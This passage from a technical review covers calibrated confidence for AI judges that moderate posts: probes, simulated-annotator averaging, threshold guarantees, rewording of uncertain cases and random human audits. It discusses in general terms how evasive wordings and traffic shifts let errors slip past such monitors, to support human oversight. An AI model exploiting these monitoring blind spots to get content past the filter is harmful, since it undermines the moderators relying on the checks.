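The probes' low calibration error suits the cost rule, but they help less when the number of reviewers is fixed. On JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs with known answers, their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.71 across seven judges. They ranked errors best for five of the seven, but their lead in AUROC was at most 0.02. For GPT-OSS-20B, a score computed from the raw logits did much better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.620. A probe also fits only one version of a judge, so the operator may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes.

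### Simulated annotators

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combined a form of spread with a formal guarantee. Its judges chose the better of two responses, and the aim was to match the majority choice of human annotators.

They ran the judge five times on each case. Each prompt included five example judgments from a different human annotator, so that each run imitated one person. The confidence is the average probability of the preferred answer:

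c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ p(y | x, examples from annotator j),

with the sum running over the N annotators. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree, and also when they all lean only slightly the same way.

For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, averaging over varied prompts with example judgments for the model to imitate raised AUROC from 0.642 with token confidence to 0.723 and cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. In a control experiment that gave the example judgments random labels, AUROC was still 0.705 and ECE 0.113. This suggests that most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. On a set of summaries, random labels again gave most of the improvement in calibration (ECE) but almost none in ranking (AUROC).

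### A threshold with a guarantee

To choose the threshold, Jung and colleagues used 500 cases with human labels. For each possible threshold, they counted the accepted verdicts and calculated the share that disagreed with the human label. They then computed an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that would be too low at most 10% of the time. They started at the highest threshold and lowered it as long as the bound stayed below the target.

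For example, if 10 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with the human label, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is about 7.6%. This bound meets a 10% target but not a 7% target. With a probability of at least 90%, the chosen threshold keeps the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts below the target.

In 1,000 random splits of data from Chatbot Arena, the method met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of splits and accepted 63% of cases. Without selection, GPT-4 agreed with people on 78% of cases. On the summaries, with a target of 90%, a simpler method that used GPT-4's observed disagreement rate without an upper bound met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

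Stricter targets need many more labels. Even if the judge never disagrees with the human label, the bound falls below 10% only after 22 accepted verdicts, below 1% after 230 and below 0.1% after 2,302. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted cases. Suppose 5% of accepted posts are in a rare dialect, and the judge disagrees with the human label on 40% of those and 8% of the rest. The overall disagreement rate is 9.6%, so the system still meets a 10% target.

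Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the method assumes agreement with people rises with confidence, and show cases with GPT-4 as the judge where it doesn't. The guarantee still holds if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance. To end at a bad threshold, the procedure must first accept the highest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is bounded at 10%. But coverage falls when a cluster of confident errors stops the procedure early. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by training a small network to rank cases by likely agreement, but the network needs the judge's answer under every subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that would take 155 runs per case.

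### When the traffic changes

The assumption that matters most is that the labelled cases and the new ones come independently from the same distribution. A new slang term, a news event or a new evasion method breaks it. Suppose 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong when the operator sets the threshold. If a new way to disguise threats later makes up 10% of the accepted posts, and the judge is wrong on 60% of those, the error rate rises to

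0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%.

The threshold and the confidence scores would look the same as before.

Jung and colleagues tested one change of this kind by setting the threshold on responses from one group of chatbots and applying it to responses from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. The change was mild, because all the responses came from the same site and none was written to fool the judge.

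A trained error predictor relies on a similar assumption, as CorrectGuard's uneven results on unseen datasets show. Retraining the predictor and choosing a new threshold can restore its performance, but both require labelled examples of the new traffic.

### Rewording only the doubtful cases

Running a judge on *k* rewordings takes about *k* times the compute of one verdict. Simulating annotators also raises the cost. Jung and colleagues used a chain of judges that passed a case to a more expensive model only when the cheaper one's confidence was low. With a single prompt per judge, the chain cost 0.66 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every case and accepted 60.9% of cases. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.85 times as much and accepted 63.2%.

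An operator can avoid most of this extra computation by using the signals in stages. The system reads token confidence for every post, rewords only the posts with the lowest confidence, and then ranks those again by their average probability over the rewordings. If it rewords a share *s* of posts *k* times each, the average number of passes per post is 1 + s × k. Rewording the lowest-confidence tenth five times each takes an average of 1.5 passes per post, compared with 6 if every post is reworded.

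*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT classifiers on text unlike their training data. A language model rewrote each text four ways, and the classifier averaged its predictions over the original and the rewrites. Rewriting only the texts where the prediction's entropy was above a threshold reduced the share of texts to rewrite by an average of 58% over three tasks.

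| Task | Accuracy, no rewriting | Accuracy, all texts rewritten | Accuracy, only uncertain texts rewritten | Share rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1% | 56.9% | 56.2% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 53.9% | 60.8% | 58.3% | 66% |
| News topics | 88.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 4% |

These figures are for rewrites in the style of the classifier's training data. Plain paraphrases worked better on toxicity, raising accuracy to 64.4% when applied to every text and to 61.1% when applied only to the uncertain two-thirds. The 3.3-point difference came from the confident third, so paraphrasing corrected about one in ten of those verdicts, net of the ones it made wrong. The classifier was barely better than chance on this data, so a good judge would probably make fewer confident errors.

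The main weakness of staging is that it doesn't reword confident verdicts, which can also be wrong. Suppose a judge makes 500 errors on 10,000 posts, and half of them are among the 1,000 least confident verdicts. Rewording can help reviewers find those 250, but the other 250 are never reworded, whatever the value of *k*. The confident group also includes many of the posts worded to get past the filter, where spread is most likely to help. An operator could reword a small random sample of confident cases, or run a different guard once on all of them, but neither would find errors that stay the same across wordings and models.

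### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on any uncertainty score. The operator randomly samples the verdicts the system would accept, and people label those posts without seeing the verdicts. Every accepted verdict has a known chance of selection, so the sample's error rate estimates the error rate among all accepted verdicts, including errors that are confident and stable.

Audits can measure the error rate, but they don't catch many of the errors. The estimate is rough unless the sample is large. If 10 of 500 audited verdicts are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. If 300 audits find no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%.

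Sampling "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately makes audits more informative, because the two kinds can have very different error rates. Suppose the system accepts 9,000 "safe" verdicts and 500 "unsafe" ones. Auditors check 300 "safe" verdicts and find 3 errors, then check 100 "unsafe" verdicts and find 20. The estimated totals are 90 misses and 100 false alarms, an overall error rate of 2%. Dividing the 23 errors by the 400 audits would overstate the rate at 5.75%, because the auditors deliberately sampled a larger share of the "unsafe" verdicts. Auditors can also sample separately by language, kind of harm or level of confidence.

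Operators can also target audits more finely. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* tests seven ways to choose cases for human labelling and reports up to 41% better precision than random selection when measuring a judge's agreement with people. Part of the audit should still be random, because a method that chooses cases by their features can miss a new kind of error.

Audit labels also correct statistics that come from the judge alone. A guard with Qwen3Guard's error rates, a 7% false-alarm rate and a 46% miss rate, would flag 8.2% of posts if only 2.5% were harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a set of human labels to remove this kind of bias and to compute confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both the judged cases and the labels. In this example, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flag rate and dividing by the difference between the catch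 rate and the false-alarm rate recovers the true figure:

(0.082 − 0.07) / (0.54 − 0.07) ≈ 0.025.

Labels from the audit are the right ones for retraining an error predictor or choosing a new threshold. The review queue contains only cases that the current score marked as doubtful, so a predictor trained on its labels alone would have no examples of confident errors. If the audited error rate rises clearly above the rate the threshold was supposed to guarantee, the traffic has probably changed, and the operator should lower coverage until there are enough new labels to reset the threshold.

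Audits take reviewers' time away from the queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 posts a day and the operator reserves 50 of those reviews for random audits of accepted verdicts. If the 50 posts displaced from the queue each have a 12% chance of error, about six more errors will go uncorrected each day. At an error rate of 2% among accepted verdicts, the audits will catch about one, for a net increase of about five uncorrected errors a day. In return, the operator gets 350 randomly sampled labels a week, enough to notice within a week if the error rate among accepted verdicts has risen from 2% to 6%.
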